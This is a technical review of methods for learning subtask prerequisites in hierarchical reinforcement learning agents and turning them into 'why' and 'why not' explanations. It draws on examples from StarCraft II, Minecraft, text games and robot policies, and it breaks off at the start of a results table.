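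The agent explores for a few episodes and then looks for a rule f such that e = f(x) at every recorded step. It learns a separate rule for each subtask, in the form of a decision tree. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about which subtasks are complete. At each point, the algorithm chooses the question that best separates eligible cases from ineligible ones, using a measure called Gini impurity:

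impurity = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

Here, p is the share of eligible cases in a group. The impurity is 0 if all the cases are alike and 0.5 if they are evenly mixed.

"Get" is eligible in two of the four rows of the lamp table, so the impurity is 0.5. Splitting on the lamp gives two pairs with one eligible row each, which leaves the impurity at 0.5. Splitting on being at the block gives one pair with both eligible rows and one with neither, which reduces the impurity to 0, so the tree uses only the block split.

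The algorithm then turns each tree into a logical expression. It joins the answers along each path to "eligible" with AND, writes a "no" as NOT, and joins separate paths with OR. For example, if the agent can hold only one block, the expression for "Get" is "at the block AND NOT holding a block". Together, these expressions make up the subtask graph. In one test game, the agent must transform a chest AND transform a diamond before it can pick up a duck.

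The tree would also test only the block if it had just the three rows from successful episodes, because that test separates them perfectly. The short rule happens to be right here. But if the agent did need the lamp to see the block, those three rows would not change, and the tree would omit a real prerequisite. The agent has to visit the state in the missing row to tell these two cases apart.

An exploration bonus encourages it to do so:

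bonus = [1 if x is new, otherwise 0] × Σᵢ log(nᵢ(0) + nᵢ(1)) / nᵢ(eᵢ)

For each subtask i, nᵢ(1) counts the steps so far on which it was eligible, nᵢ(0) counts the steps on which it was not, and eᵢ is its eligibility now. Suppose "Get" has been eligible on 2 of 100 steps. When the agent reaches a new combination, "Get" adds log(100)/2, or about 2.3, to the bonus if it is eligible and about 0.05 if it is not. The first factor limits the bonus to new combinations, so an agent that always lit the lamp would earn a bonus for going to the block in the dark.

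The researchers tested the method in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players need certain buildings before they can construct others or train troops. They checked the inferred rules on every possible combination of completed subtasks, including those that the agent would rarely meet. After 20 episodes, the rules had more than 94% precision and 96% recall, averaged over 163 preconditions. Precision is the share of combinations marked as eligible by a rule that really are eligible, and recall is the share of eligible combinations that the rule finds.

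Treating a habit as a prerequisite lowers a rule's recall. In the lamp table, the rule "at the block AND lamp on" has 100% precision but only 50% recall, because it misses the eligible row with the lamp off. A rule with no conditions has 100% recall but only 50% precision. In StarCraft II, the agent learned through its graph that buildings such as the sensor tower and the engineering bay were unnecessary for training its troops, and it stopped constructing them.

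These results are strong, but the agent got each subtask's completion and eligibility from the environment, so it never had to work out whether it had finished a subtask or try one to find out whether it was possible. It learned only how eligibility depends on completion, but that is the part of an enabling explanation that the STG can't provide.

In *Fast Inference and Transfer of Compositional Task Structures for Few-shot Task Generalization*, Sohn, Woo and colleagues (2022) extended the method so that an agent could reuse what it learned on earlier tasks. They tested it on simulated checkouts from 15 real websites, including Amazon, Walmart and Expedia. Each subtask was an action such as filling in a text field or clicking a button. On a new website, the agent inferred a graph from its experience there and chose actions by combining that graph with the one from the most similar earlier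 site.

After training on one other website, the agent completed more than 75% of checkouts on each of five sites before exploring them. After 1,000 steps on the Walmart checkout, its graph lacked only two prerequisites, both for the button that continues to payment. The environment still reported the status of every subtask.

Reusing a graph makes it less clear where an explanation comes from. Some websites require a shipping address and others don't. If the agent says it must enter an address before it can pay, that requirement should come from the graph for the current site, not from an earlier graph that may describe a different shop.

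### A prerequisite is a condition of the world

The block-stacking agent skips "Find" when it starts in front of its block, so "Get" requires the agent to be at the block, and "Find" is only one way to reach it.

Suppose the completion entry for "Find" records whether the agent has carried out "Find" during the episode. An agent that starts across the room and one that starts at the block both have a 0 for "Find", but only the second can get the block, so no rule based on that entry can fit both cases. Subtask graph inference avoids this contradiction by defining a subtask as complete whenever the current state meets its end condition, provided the environment sets the entries accordingly.

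A subtask's effects can also disappear. *Possibility Before Utility* (Costales, Iqbal and Sha, 2022) gives the example of a cook who prepares noodles and then spills them on the floor. The cook has completed "cook noodles" but can't mix the noodles with the sauce. The paper's method, Hierarchical Affordance Learning (HAL), therefore uses the current state to learn which subtasks the environment allows, or affords.

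HAL needs less information from the environment than subtask graph inference does. It receives a signal when the agent completes a listed subtask, but it isn't told which subtasks are eligible. A neural network uses the agent's view and inventory to estimate whether each subtask is possible now, meaning that the agent could complete it without completing another listed subtask first. The high-level policy then chooses mainly among the possible subtasks.

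Successes provide reliable training examples. If the agent gets a block, "Get" was possible throughout that attempt, even if the agent was trying to do something else. Failures are ambiguous because the subtask may have been impossible or the agent may have been bad at it. Early in training, lack of skill causes so many failures that they would overwhelm the useful evidence.

HAL deals with this by learning to group similar situations. It assumes that what is possible rarely changes between one completed subtask and the next, so it learns similar representations for the states in that interval. It then ignores a failure if the state closely resembles ones in which the agent succeeded at the same subtask. For example, an agent that fumbles a block in a situation where it has often picked one up would not learn that "Get" was impossible there.

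Costales and colleagues tested HAL in two grid games, a crafting game based on Minecraft and a game where the agent finds keys and opens doors to reach a treasure chest. HAL learned much faster than the best comparison method and almost as well as a version that knew which subtasks were possible. Without the filter for misleading failures, it ruled out too many subtasks, and its learning in the treasure game became unstable.

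In another test, items disappeared from the agent's inventory at random. When each step had a 1-in-100 chance of a disappearance, the comparison method's success rate fell by half, while HAL still reached the same success rate as without disappearances. HAL can adapt because it uses the agent's current inventory. *ConditionNET* (2025) applies a similar idea to monitoring robots. Its model can detect that a bottle is gone and that the precondition for the robot's next action is therefore no longer met.

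HAL estimates whether "Get" is possible but not why, which is a drawback for explanation. Someone would have to compare its estimates for different states, such as with the lamp on and off, to identify the condition. The estimate also depends on the list of subtasks. If "Find" is not on the list, "Get" counts as possible from across the room, because the agent can walk to the block without completing any other listed subtask.

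### Changing one condition at a time

The simplest way to find out whether the agent needs the lamp is to switch it off and have the agent try to get the block. In the study of causes, setting a variable in this way is an intervention, written "do". With the agent at the block in both cases, the lamp has no effect on success if

P(get | do(lamp on)) = P(get | do(lamp off))

If the agent gets the block 95% of the time either way, the lamp is not a prerequisite.

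*Causality-driven Hierarchical Structure Discovery for Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2022) makes interventions part of training. The agent can't directly set the game's variables, such as how many stone pickaxes or how much iron ore it has, so it uses its skills to change them. Once it has learned to obtain stone pickaxes, it varies their number and records what happens to the other variables. A causal discovery algorithm then looks for links, such as one from stone pickaxes to iron ore.

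When the algorithm finds a link, the agent tries to learn how to change the new variable, using the skills it already has. If it succeeds often enough, it can use that variable for further interventions. This repeats until no new links appear. In a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, graphs from these interventions were more accurate than graphs from random actions.

The graph sometimes left out intermediate steps. For instance, it linked sticks directly to iron ore, although the agent needs the stick to make a stone pickaxe and the pickaxe to mine the ore. The explanation "It gets a stick so that it can get iron ore" is correct, but a newcomer still wouldn't know what the stick is for. Peng and colleagues also note that their method works only with discrete variables, such as the number of pickaxes.

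*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes subgoals that require all their parents (AND) from those that require any one (OR). In the paper's example, making a pickaxe requires both wood and stone. An agent that experiments with stone alone gets no pickaxe and may conclude that stone is irrelevant. When it has both, it discovers that they lead to the pickaxe. A test that changes one condition can therefore mislead unless the other prerequisites are already met, so the agent must be at the block for the lamp test.

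They also have the agent choose interventions that seem likely to help it reach the final goal, whereas Peng and colleagues chose them at random. In experiments, this reduced the training needed, particularly when each subgoal had few links to others.

Their discovery algorithm averaged 12.3 errors in the graph, compared with 19.8 for the earlier algorithm on which Peng and colleagues based theirs. It added far fewer false links (6.3 against 15.6) but missed slightly more real ones (6.0 against 4.2). This is a good trade-off for explanations, because a false link produces an explanation that wrongly presents a step as required, while a missing link usually only leaves an action unexplained.

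Khorasani and colleagues prove that interventions can identify only some prerequisites, which they call discoverable. Their theory assumes that a subgoal, once achieved, stays achieved. Suppose a stone pickaxe requires wood and stone, and getting stone requires a wooden pickaxe, which itself requires wood. The agent can then never have stone without wood, so no experiment can show whether the stone pickaxe needs wood directly. This hardly matters for many explanations, since the agent needs wood either way. The assumption fits blocks less well, because an agent that puts a block down no longer holds it.

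### Achievement graphs

Games with many achievements are a natural test for these methods. *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023) uses Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with 22 achievements. To make a wood pickaxe, for example, the agent has to collect wood, place a table and stand near the table. The first two are achievements but standing near the table is not, so a graph that contains only achievements would omit that prerequisite.

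*Learning Achievement Structure for Structured Exploration in Domains with Sparse Reward* (2023) presents a method that learns such a graph for Crafter without achievement labels. It clusters similar achievements, infers their dependencies from the agent's episodes, and uses the graph to decide what to attempt next. People would still have to name the clusters before using them in an explanation. Because the dependencies are inferred from episodes, a habit could also appear as a dependency unless the agent had tried the achievements in enough different orders.

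### Prerequisites from language models

A language model can suggest prerequisites before the agent has done anything, because its training text describes what many tasks require. For example, it might well rate a lamp as unlikely to be needed for picking up a block. But its suggestions may be wrong for a particular game, so the agent has to test them.

*Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent called XENON. A language model writes the agent's first dependency graph, starting from human-written plans for three goals. When the agent obtains a new item, it replaces the model's predicted requirements for that item with the materials it actually used.

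Failures are harder to interpret, because the agent learns only that an attempt failed. It may have lacked an ingredient, or it may have tried to craft something it should have smelted. XENON tries the other actions before changing the listed requirements. If mining, crafting and smelting all fail repeatedly, it treats the requirements as wrong and replaces them with those of similarly named items it has already obtained.

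Lee and colleagues measured the share of 67 items for which the agent had exactly the right requirements. The share was about 0.6 and 0.9 in two versions of Minecraft where the agent's low-level control was imperfect, and 0.97 in a text version with perfect control. When the language model instead revised its own graph after failures, the share stalled at about 0.4 in the first two versions.

They also changed the text game's recipes to contradict what the language model had learned. XENON still scored 0.97. When the language model corrected the recipes itself, with XENON's method still correcting the actions, the score was 0.30, down from 0.57 under the original rules. When nothing corrected the recipes, it was 0.13. A language model may therefore seem to know an environment's prerequisites when it is only recalling the usual ones.

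Poor skills also limited what XENON could learn. In the version where it scored about 0.6, it learned none of the requirements for items made with redstone, a material in the game, because its controller couldn't gather enough resources to test them. With a better controller, it learned five of the six. An agent that can't carry out a subtask has little evidence about what the subtask requires, which is the problem HAL's filter addresses.

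*Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to suggest which subtasks must come before others and to write several plans for each instruction. An agent practises the plans, and the language model is trained to favour those that work. This tests whole plans, so a plan with an unnecessary "Light" step could still do well. The benchmark partly guards against this, because an episode fails if the agent triggers achievements that the instruction doesn't call for. But the training gives low priority to plans that bring little early progress and doesn't mark them as wrong, so a plan's rank is weak evidence about any single prerequisite.

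Failed episodes are worth keeping for this purpose. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) varies the mix of successes and failures in the records of past attempts that language models turn into written skills. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, failures often revealed invalid actions and dead ends, information that the STG discards.

An agent can also choose the most informative actions to try. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes learners that choose actions to reduce their uncertainty, then update their model after each result. In the lamp example, the most informative action is to try "Get" in the dark.

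### How accurate the methods are

| Method | Test | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Autonomous Inference of Subtask Dependencies* | StarCraft II, 163 preconditions | Precision and recall | Over 94% and 96% |
| Sohn and colleagues | Walmart checkout | Errors in the graph | 2 missing links |
| Khorasani and colleagues | Two-dimensional Minecraft | Errors in the graph | 12.3 on average |
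| Lee and colleagues | Three versions of Minecraft, 67 items | Items with exactly the right requirements | About 0.6, 0.9 and 0.97 |

These results can't be used to rank the methods. Lee and colleagues count an item with one wrong ingredient as a complete failure, while a rule with one wrong condition can still have high precision and recall. The first two methods also received eligibility from the environment, which removes the hardest part of the problem. XENON learned only from success or failure, so its 0.9 with imperfect control is arguably the more impressive result.

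### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on what information the environment provides and whether anyone can experiment with it. The options below are in order of preference, and the first that applies is usually the best place to start.

1. If the environment reports completion and eligibility, use subtask graph inference and reward the agent for reaching new combinations of completed subtasks.
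2. If it doesn't report eligibility but someone can set up chosen situations, test each suspected prerequisite directly. Remove one condition, keep the others in place, and have the agent attempt the subtask several times.
3. If there are too many conditions to test by hand, and they are discrete variables that the agent can learn to change, use causal discovery with the agent's own interventions.
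4. If the agent can practise but receives only observations and a signal for each completed subtask, use HAL to learn what is possible, then compare states to find the conditions responsible.
5. If there is only a fixed log, but it includes failed attempts, fit a decision tree to the successes and failures of each subtask. First remove failures that probably reflect poor skill, such as those in situations where the agent has also succeeded.
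6. If the log contains only successes, list the conditions that held every time and treat them as candidates. A person or a language model can suggest which are plausible, but until someone tests them, the explanation should say that the agent usually lights the lamp before it gets the block, and leave out "must".

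## Turning the learned structure into an explanation

To turn a tested prerequisite into an explanation, a program has to connect it to what the agent is doing when someone asks. It must find the current subtask, find what that subtask enables on the way to the goal, decide how much of this chain of subtasks to state, and fill in a sentence. Shu and colleagues didn't build such a program for their block-stacking agent, but the agent already has most of the parts the program would need.

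### Answering "why?"

Suppose the agent is working on "Stack blue" and walking towards a blue block when a user asks why. The program first checks the top level's switch. If the switch has handed control to the base policy, the current subtask is the instruction given to that policy, here "Get blue". Another instruction, such as "Find blue", may sit below that, followed by a primitive action, such as a step forward. All three correctly describe what the agent is doing. The program should normally explain "Get blue", which is closest to the task the user cares about, and keep the others for users who want more detail.

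Next, the program must determine what "Get blue" makes possible. For this it needs the subtasks' prerequisites as well as the stochastic temporal grammar (STG). With the STG alone, it could only look up the next subtask, which for this task is usually "Find blue", and it would output "It is getting a blue block so that it can find the other one". That explanation is false, because the agent could look for the other block with empty hands. Suppose someone has tested the prerequisites and found the following.

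| Subtask | What it requires | What it brings about |
|---|---|---|
| Get blue | Empty hands | The agent holds a blue block |
| Find blue | Nothing | The agent is at a blue block |
| Put blue, to make a stack | Holding a blue block AND being at another one | One blue block is on top of the other |

The program follows the STG's most likely route until it reaches a subtask that requires the current subtask's effect. The route is "Get blue", "Find blue", "Put blue". Only "Put blue" requires the agent to hold a block, so the explanation names that subtask.

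The agent hasn't selected "Put blue" yet, so the explanation shouldn't present it as a plan. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the STG gives "Find blue" a probability of 0.7 after "Get blue", and "Put blue" a probability of 0.8 after "Find blue". The probability of the whole route is then 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so an explanation that the agent will find the other block next and then put this one on it would be wrong almost half the time. The explanation could instead say that the agent must hold a block before it can put it on the other one, which is always true. Fernandes and Sardinha give a similar warning about their Overcooked agent, whose subtask choices are reactions to the current situation and not commitments.

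The program must also decide how many links to state. A sensible default is the current subtask and one subtask that it enables, plus the final goal if the user might not know it. The user can ask "why?" again for more, and each answer can move one link along the chain, such as from the stick to the stone pickaxe and then to the iron ore in Minecraft. After the last link, the program can only answer that someone gave the agent the task.

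Finally, the program fills in a template such as this one:

"It is [current subtask] because it must [condition] before it can [enabled subtask]."

For the block-stacking agent, the result is "It is getting a blue block because it must hold one before it can put it on the other." If nobody has tested the prerequisite, the program needs a weaker template, such as "It is getting a blue block. In successful attempts, it usually looks for the other blue block next."

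A person wrote the words "because" and "must" into the template before the agent did anything. The agent's experience can help determine which template applies and what fills the gaps, but it doesn't supply the claim that one thing is the reason for another.

### Answering "why not?"

A "why not?" question is about something the agent could have chosen but didn't. The program can check that alternative against the prerequisites and the goal.

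| What the agent is doing | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Get blue" | Why not "Put blue"? | It can't put down a blue block yet because it isn't holding one. |
| "Get blue" | Why not "Get red"? | It could get a red block, but that wouldn't help it stack the blue ones. |
| "Find blue", while holding a blue block | Why not "Put blue"? | It could put the block down here, but it must be at the other blue block to make a stack. |
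| "Get blue" | Why not the other blue block? | The instruction is the same for both blocks, so the named subtasks don't explain the choice. |
| "Turn left", chosen directly by the top level | Why not "Get blue"? | It chose to turn left without using a named subtask, so no named subtask applies to this step. |

The answers about holding a block or standing in the right place are facts about the game, so they don't prove that this agent rejected "Put blue" for either reason. When both alternatives are possible and useful, the program can report only how strongly the agent preferred one, for example with a probability of 0.83 against 0.10, which doesn't explain why the agent preferred it.

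*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) describes a program that answers such questions for robots controlled by behaviour trees, a common way to organise a robot's decisions. The program builds a causal model from the tree's structure and domain knowledge, then searches for changes that would have led the robot to decide differently.

The table's last row concerns the augmented flat policy. If the user asks "Why is it turning left?", the correct output is "It is turning left. No named subtask applies to this step." The program can also state that the agent's task is "Stack blue", but that doesn't explain the turn. A badly written program might give a more satisfying but wrong answer by reporting the unused instruction that the agent samples on such a step, or by repeating the previous subtask, which has already ended.

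The program can explain a primitive action in the usual way when it falls within a named subtask. For example, if the top level has issued "Get blue" and the level below chooses "pick up" directly, the program can explain "pick up" because "Get blue" still applies.

### Opportunity chains

Psychologists call chains of this form, in which A enables B and B causes C, opportunity chains. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Madumal et al., 2020) takes the idea from Denis Hilton and his colleagues, who distinguish it from four other kinds of causal chain. In one example, a storm leaves water on the ground, the water lets ice form, and someone slips on the ice. The storm created the opportunity for the fall but didn't cause it directly. In the same way, getting a blue block makes it possible to put it on the other block, which completes the stack.

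Madumal and colleagues use "distal action" for a later action that the current one enables. In their StarCraft II example, an agent can't train marines until it has built barracks, so training marines is the distal action when it builds barracks. In psychology, by contrast, a "distal" cause is a remote one in the past.

To find out whether people explain agents in this way, the researchers collected 240 explanations from 30 participants who watched agents play StarCraft II. A third received no explanation of the agent's behaviour, a third received explanations based on states and actions, and a third received causal explanations. In each of eight rounds, participants then watched new behaviour, predicted the agent's next action, and explained the behaviour in their own words. The researchers marked every concept that appeared in the participants' explanations.

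The participants mentioned the agent's actions and features of the game most often. The third most frequent code was "temporal", which the researchers connect with future actions. One participant wrote that the agent would want barracks "so that it can then train soldiers", which is an enabling explanation in everyday language.

The study shows that people readily explain agents this way, but not how often they do. The paper's introduction says the explanations "predominantly" referred to a future action, which is hard to reconcile with the temporal code ranking third. That code is also defined broadly enough to include any reference to time. And the participants had just predicted the agent's next action on the same page, which may have encouraged them to write about the future.

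### The distal explanation model

Madumal and colleagues built a program that gives explanations of this kind, and later tested it with 90 people. Their agents don't have named subtasks, so the program can't read the current subtask from a high-level policy and instead combines three components.

The first component is a surrogate for the agent, a decision tree trained on states and actions recorded while the agent was learning. The researchers limit the tree to as many end points as the agent has actions, which keeps the paths short. When someone asks about an action, the program follows the tree to that action and collects the conditions along the way, such as "there are 4 allied units" and "there is 1 barracks". These conditions describe the tree's choices, which may sometimes differ from the agent's.

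The program also has a causal graph whose nodes are quantities such as the number of barracks, allied units and enemy buildings destroyed. An arrow from one quantity to another means that the first affects the second when the agent takes a particular action. To explain an action, the program follows the arrows from that action to the rewards and discards any condition from the tree that isn't on this path. It presents the rewards at the end of the path as the agent's goal.

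The remaining component is a recurrent neural network that predicts the distal action from the recent states and actions. It is trained to predict the next action in the agent's records that lies on the same causal chain. The program includes the prediction in the explanation only if the predicted action is on the causal chain for the current action.

In one example, the agent trains a marine and the user asks why it didn't build barracks. Without the distal action, the answer is that training a marine gives the agent more units, and that its goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. With the distal action, the answer also includes what the marine is for, which is "to enable the action attack".

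The distal version also includes the claim that the agent has fewer units than "the optimal number 18", but 18 doesn't appear in the paper's calculation, which gives the current number as 10 and the alternative as 5. The mistake may be only in the written example, but it shows that a templated explanation sounds just as certain when a number is wrong.

To answer "why not?", the program looks for a small change that would alter the tree's decision. In another example, the agent has three barracks, and the tree's decision would be to build more if the agent had two or fewer. The program lowers the number to 1.99, which changes the decision to building barracks, and contrasts 3 with 1.99. The 1.99 should be rounded before a user sees it, because the number of barracks is always whole.

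In the explanation "train marines to enable attack", the word "enable" depends mainly on the causal graph, which provides the causal connection. The neural network learns which action comes next, so by itself it can't distinguish a prerequisite from a habit. The researchers made all their graphs by hand, for StarCraft II and for five standard test environments. They acknowledge that this may be infeasible in larger domains and propose to learn the graphs in future work. In the marines example, the agent's experience contributed the prediction of an attack, while people drew the chain that connects marines to attacking. A subtask graph learned from the agent's own attempts could replace some of that manual work.

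### Explaining a move by its chance of success

*Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario* (Muñoz, Portugal and colleagues, 2022) explains an agent's moves by how likely each is to succeed. The agent steers a spaceship around a grid of 100 squares. It must escape from an area with four black holes, collect a shield, and fly into a wormhole to get home. If it enters the wormhole without the shield, it fails. The researchers defined these three subtasks by hand and trained the agent on each separately.

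During training, the program counts how often the agent makes each move from each square, and how many of those moves belong to a successful attempt. It divides the second number by the first to get the probability of success. If the agent moved down from a square 50 times, and 30 of those moves belonged to successful attempts, the probability would be 60%. A template turns these probabilities into an answer. If someone asks why the agent didn't go left, the answer is that going left would have given it a 25% chance of escaping the black holes, compared with 60% for going down.

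This comparison is easy to understand, and the method needs no causal graph. But the percentages describe attempts during training, when the agent explored by making random moves. Moving down led to escape only 60% of the time because the agent sometimes flew from the next square into a black hole. A trained agent should rarely do that, so its chance of escaping is probably much higher.

The answers also don't connect the subtasks. When the agent is next to the shield, it explains that moving down gives it a 100% chance of collecting the shield. A newcomer would still want to know why the agent needs the shield. An enabling explanation would be that the agent needs it to pass safely through the wormhole.

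Muñoz and colleagues try to cover the whole task by averaging the three probabilities for each move, but the average is hard to interpret. If an agent had chances of 90%, 80% and 70% of completing three subtasks, the average would be 80%, but its chance of completing all three would be about 50% if the results were independent. In the spaceship game, an agent that has the shield and moves into the wormhole always completes the mission, yet the average for that move is below 100%. The researchers didn't test any of these explanations with users.

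### Condensing a whole episode

*Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) explains an agent called HEX-RL that plays text adventure games such as *Zork*. In these games, an early action may only be useful much later. For example, the player must pick up a lamp long before reaching the dark place where it is needed, and gets no reward for picking it up.

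HEX-RL stores what it has learned about the game as a graph of simple facts. Its immediate explanations use templates to state the facts that most influenced an action, such as "egg is interactable" for "take egg". These facts explain little about how taking the egg serves the agent's goal, so HEX-RL also produces temporal explanations, which reduce an episode to the steps that matter most for the goal. It records 300 games with the trained agent, then applies three filters.

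The first filter estimates how often an earlier step A occurs in games that contain a later step B:

P(A | B) = games with both A and B / games with B

If the agent took the egg in every game in which it opened the egg, the probability is 1, and opening the egg becomes a possible reason for taking it. The filter keeps later steps for which this probability is above 0.5. That is a low threshold for a prerequisite, because if an agent manages B without A even once, A isn't necessary. A habit can also pass the filter easily, as in the lamp-and-block example, where P(Light | Get) would be 1.

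The next filter uses a language model trained on records of people playing text games. Given the earlier step, the model predicts 20 actions, and the filter keeps the later step if its action is among them. The last filter checks for other signs of a connection, such as a shared object or location, or a reward. These filters remove many irrelevant steps, but they rely on what people tend to do and on which things occur together, and none tests what would happen if the agent left a step out.

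In one game, the agent has to take a book from a locked room in a library. It unlocks the door, wanders into a computer room and back, opens the door, goes in and takes the book. The temporal explanation correctly leaves out the detour to the computer room. But it also leaves out unlocking the door, which the agent had to do before opening the door.

Peng and colleagues asked people to rate the temporal and immediate explanations. The temporal ones were significantly better at helping people understand the agent's actions in relation to its goal. The two kinds did about equally well on the other four measures, including how understandable and how easy to read they were. In separate comparisons, people preferred explanations made with the first two filters to those made with only the first, and preferred explanations made with all three to those made with two.

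The method works less well when many routes lead to the same place. In *Zork*, the player can reach a certain window by several paths, so no single earlier step occurs often enough to pass the first filter. The explanation for opening the window therefore contains only the action of opening it. A subtask graph would handle this better because it could include the condition "at the window" without specifying a path.

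### Showing the structure itself

Krajna and colleagues object that explanations from hierarchical policies cover only the agent's current goal. This is true of a one-sentence explanation, but the program that generates it can also show the user the subtask graph or grammar for the whole task. Saulières lists 14 works that present an agent's policy, or a surrogate for it, as a graph.

*Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) describes such a display for a person and a robot cooking together in Overcooked. Each subtask is a node in a graph, colored blue if it is ready to carry out, yellow if it isn't ready yet, and red if it is an emergency. The display changes whenever someone completes a subtask, so the person can see the current options and what still has to happen first.

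For "Stack blue", a display like this would show that the agent needs to hold one blue block and be at another. A user could infer from this that the task is impossible in a room with only one blue block, which they couldn't tell from the sentence about picking up the block. But the graph wouldn't show what the agent would do in that room, because it describes what is possible, not what the agent prefers.

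The STG gives some information about preferences, but its full table is too long to read. A useful display would show only the common entries and label them as frequencies. It should also keep them visually separate from the prerequisites, since people may easily read any arrow between two subtasks as "is needed for".

### Letting a language model choose the words

Templates are reliable but stiff, and they can't answer questions that nobody anticipated. Large language models can handle questions in the user's own words and answer follow-ups, but they may add a plausible reason that the agent didn't have.

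*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows how this happens in a simulated rescue mission, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Some engineers cleared rubble as soon as they found it, while others explored every room first. The researchers chose moments when both kinds of engineer would take the same action and asked GPT-4 to explain it. Given only the situation, or examples of the agent's behaviour, GPT-4 assumed that the engineer wanted to clear rubble and didn't identify the exploring strategy in any of the 20 cases.

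The researchers then trained a decision tree to imitate the agent and gave GPT-4 the path through the tree that led to the action. For an exploring engineer, the path was mostly checks for unexplored rooms. GPT-4 now identified the strategy in 90% of cases and invented far fewer facts. But it identified the agent's specific goal, which an enabling explanation needs, in only 35% of cases.

This problem remains with newer language models, although they are much more capable than GPT-4. If two strategies lead to the same action in the same situation, even a perfect model can't distinguish them from that situation alone and would require evidence from the agent.

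Users can't be relied on to catch the errors. The 29 participants in the study could not detect invented content. Some liked explanations they knew didn't match the agent's strategy, on the grounds that another agent might have acted for the reason given.

The participants predicted the agent's next action much better from GPT-4's wording than from a template. This is weaker evidence against templates than it seems, because the template only turned the tree's conditions into text. A short sentence about one subtask and what it enables is much easier to read than those conditions.

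Other systems give the language model a narrower job. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026), language models translate between the user and a planning program, which works out the explanation. In one example, a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match asks how to find time to cook. A language model turns this into a formal question, the planner calculates that cooking and the match can't both fit into the evening, and a language model words the answer: "You'd need to cancel the sports match." The translator is supposed to return nothing if the planner can't handle that type of question. In a pilot study, people often struggled to think of questions, so a language model also suggests some.

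*TalkToAgent* (2025) also uses language models to match a user's question to an existing explanation tool. In tests on a system of four connected tanks, it chose tools accurately.

A program can also check the wording afterwards. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) starts with a robot's ontology, a formal description of things and how they relate. The robot uses it to compare two attempts at inspecting computer parts with a person, for instance by how long they took. A language model then rewrites the resulting text, which is accurate but wordy. The new versions were shorter and clearer, and a measure of semantic similarity indicated that they kept the original meaning. This check may be too coarse for enabling explanations, because "It usually gets the block first" and "It must get the block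 first" are similar sentences, but only the second claims that getting the block is a prerequisite.

*Translate Policy to Language* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains the language model itself by reinforcement learning, with rewards from a model designed to capture how people's judgements of explanations differ. Evaluators could predict the agents' decisions more accurately from these explanations than from those of comparison methods. But a reward based on judgements of the text protects less directly against invented reasons than a fixed structure does, particularly when readers are as forgiving as those in Zhang and colleagues' study.

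For the block-stacking agent, the safest arrangement would be to have the subtask program choose the content of each explanation and use the language model only to make the wording more natural. The program would pass on the current subtask, the enabled subtask, the condition that connects them, and whether anyone has tested that condition. It would then check the finished sentence for subtasks that weren't on the list and for any "usually" that had become "must". If it found either, it would show the user the plain template instead. When no named subtask applies to a step, the program shouldn't call the language model, because there is no explanation to phrase.

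## Checking the explanation against the agent

A carefully worded explanation can name a real prerequisite and still be wrong about the agent. "It is getting a blue block because it must hold one before it can put it on the other" states a prerequisite, but it also implies that the agent is getting a blue block and that it is doing so in order to stack it. Researchers can test both of these claims on the agent.

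### From the selected subtask to the behaviour

The subtask the block-stacking agent selects is a cause of its behaviour, because the base policy takes it as input. But the base policy might not act on the subtask, or might carry it out badly. In some agents, the higher level also replaces the subtask before the lower level can finish it.

The simplest measure is the completion rate, a subtask's completions divided by its calls. Researchers should calculate it separately for each subtask, because an average can hide a low rate on one subtask if the rates on others are high.

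Anyone checking the explanation should also record what happened in the failed calls. Suppose that in 100 calls of "Get blue", the agent gets a blue block 80 times, runs out of time on the way to one 15 times, and picks up a red block 5 times. "It is getting a blue block" fairly describes the 15 slow attempts, but it is false for the 5 that ended with a red block.

Robots make errors of this second kind. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies robot policies that write a short text plan before they move. On familiar tasks from one dataset, the plans were always correct, and most failures came from movements that didn't carry them out. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the robot grasped the cream cheese. The paper's method keeps the plan and changes how the robot's movements are chosen. The policy generates several sequences of movements, a simulator predicts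 the result of each, and a vision-language model picks the one that best matches the plan. On tasks that combine known skills in new ways, this improved performance by up to 15% over earlier methods. It should also make the announced subtask a more reliable description of what the robot does, at least where a good simulator exists.

For an agent that often switches subtasks, like the one in Overcooked, it also helps to report how many steps a subtask lasts on average before the higher level replaces it. If the average is two steps, "It is getting an onion" may be true but will soon be out of date.

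### Swapping the instruction

A policy can do the right thing without using its instruction, so a high completion rate doesn't show that the instruction guides its behavior. *LangForce* (2026) describes a robot model that learned 24 simulated tasks from images, without instructions. It succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a model that received instructions. The training and test scenes were so similar that the model could usually infer the task from the image.

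Instruction swapping is a stricter test. Researchers start the agent twice from the same state, in a room with both red and blue blocks, and give it a different instruction each time:

effect of the instruction = P(gets blue | "Get blue") − P(gets blue | "Get red")

If the agent gets a blue block 95% of the time under "Get blue" and 3% of the time under "Get red", the effect is 0.92, and the colour word controls the behaviour. If the rate under "Get red" is 90% instead, the effect is only 0.05, although the completion rate for "Get blue" is still 95%.

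In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on four robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They kept the scene the same and changed the instruction to name a different object the robot could see and reach.

| Policy | Setting | Went for the newly named object | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|---|
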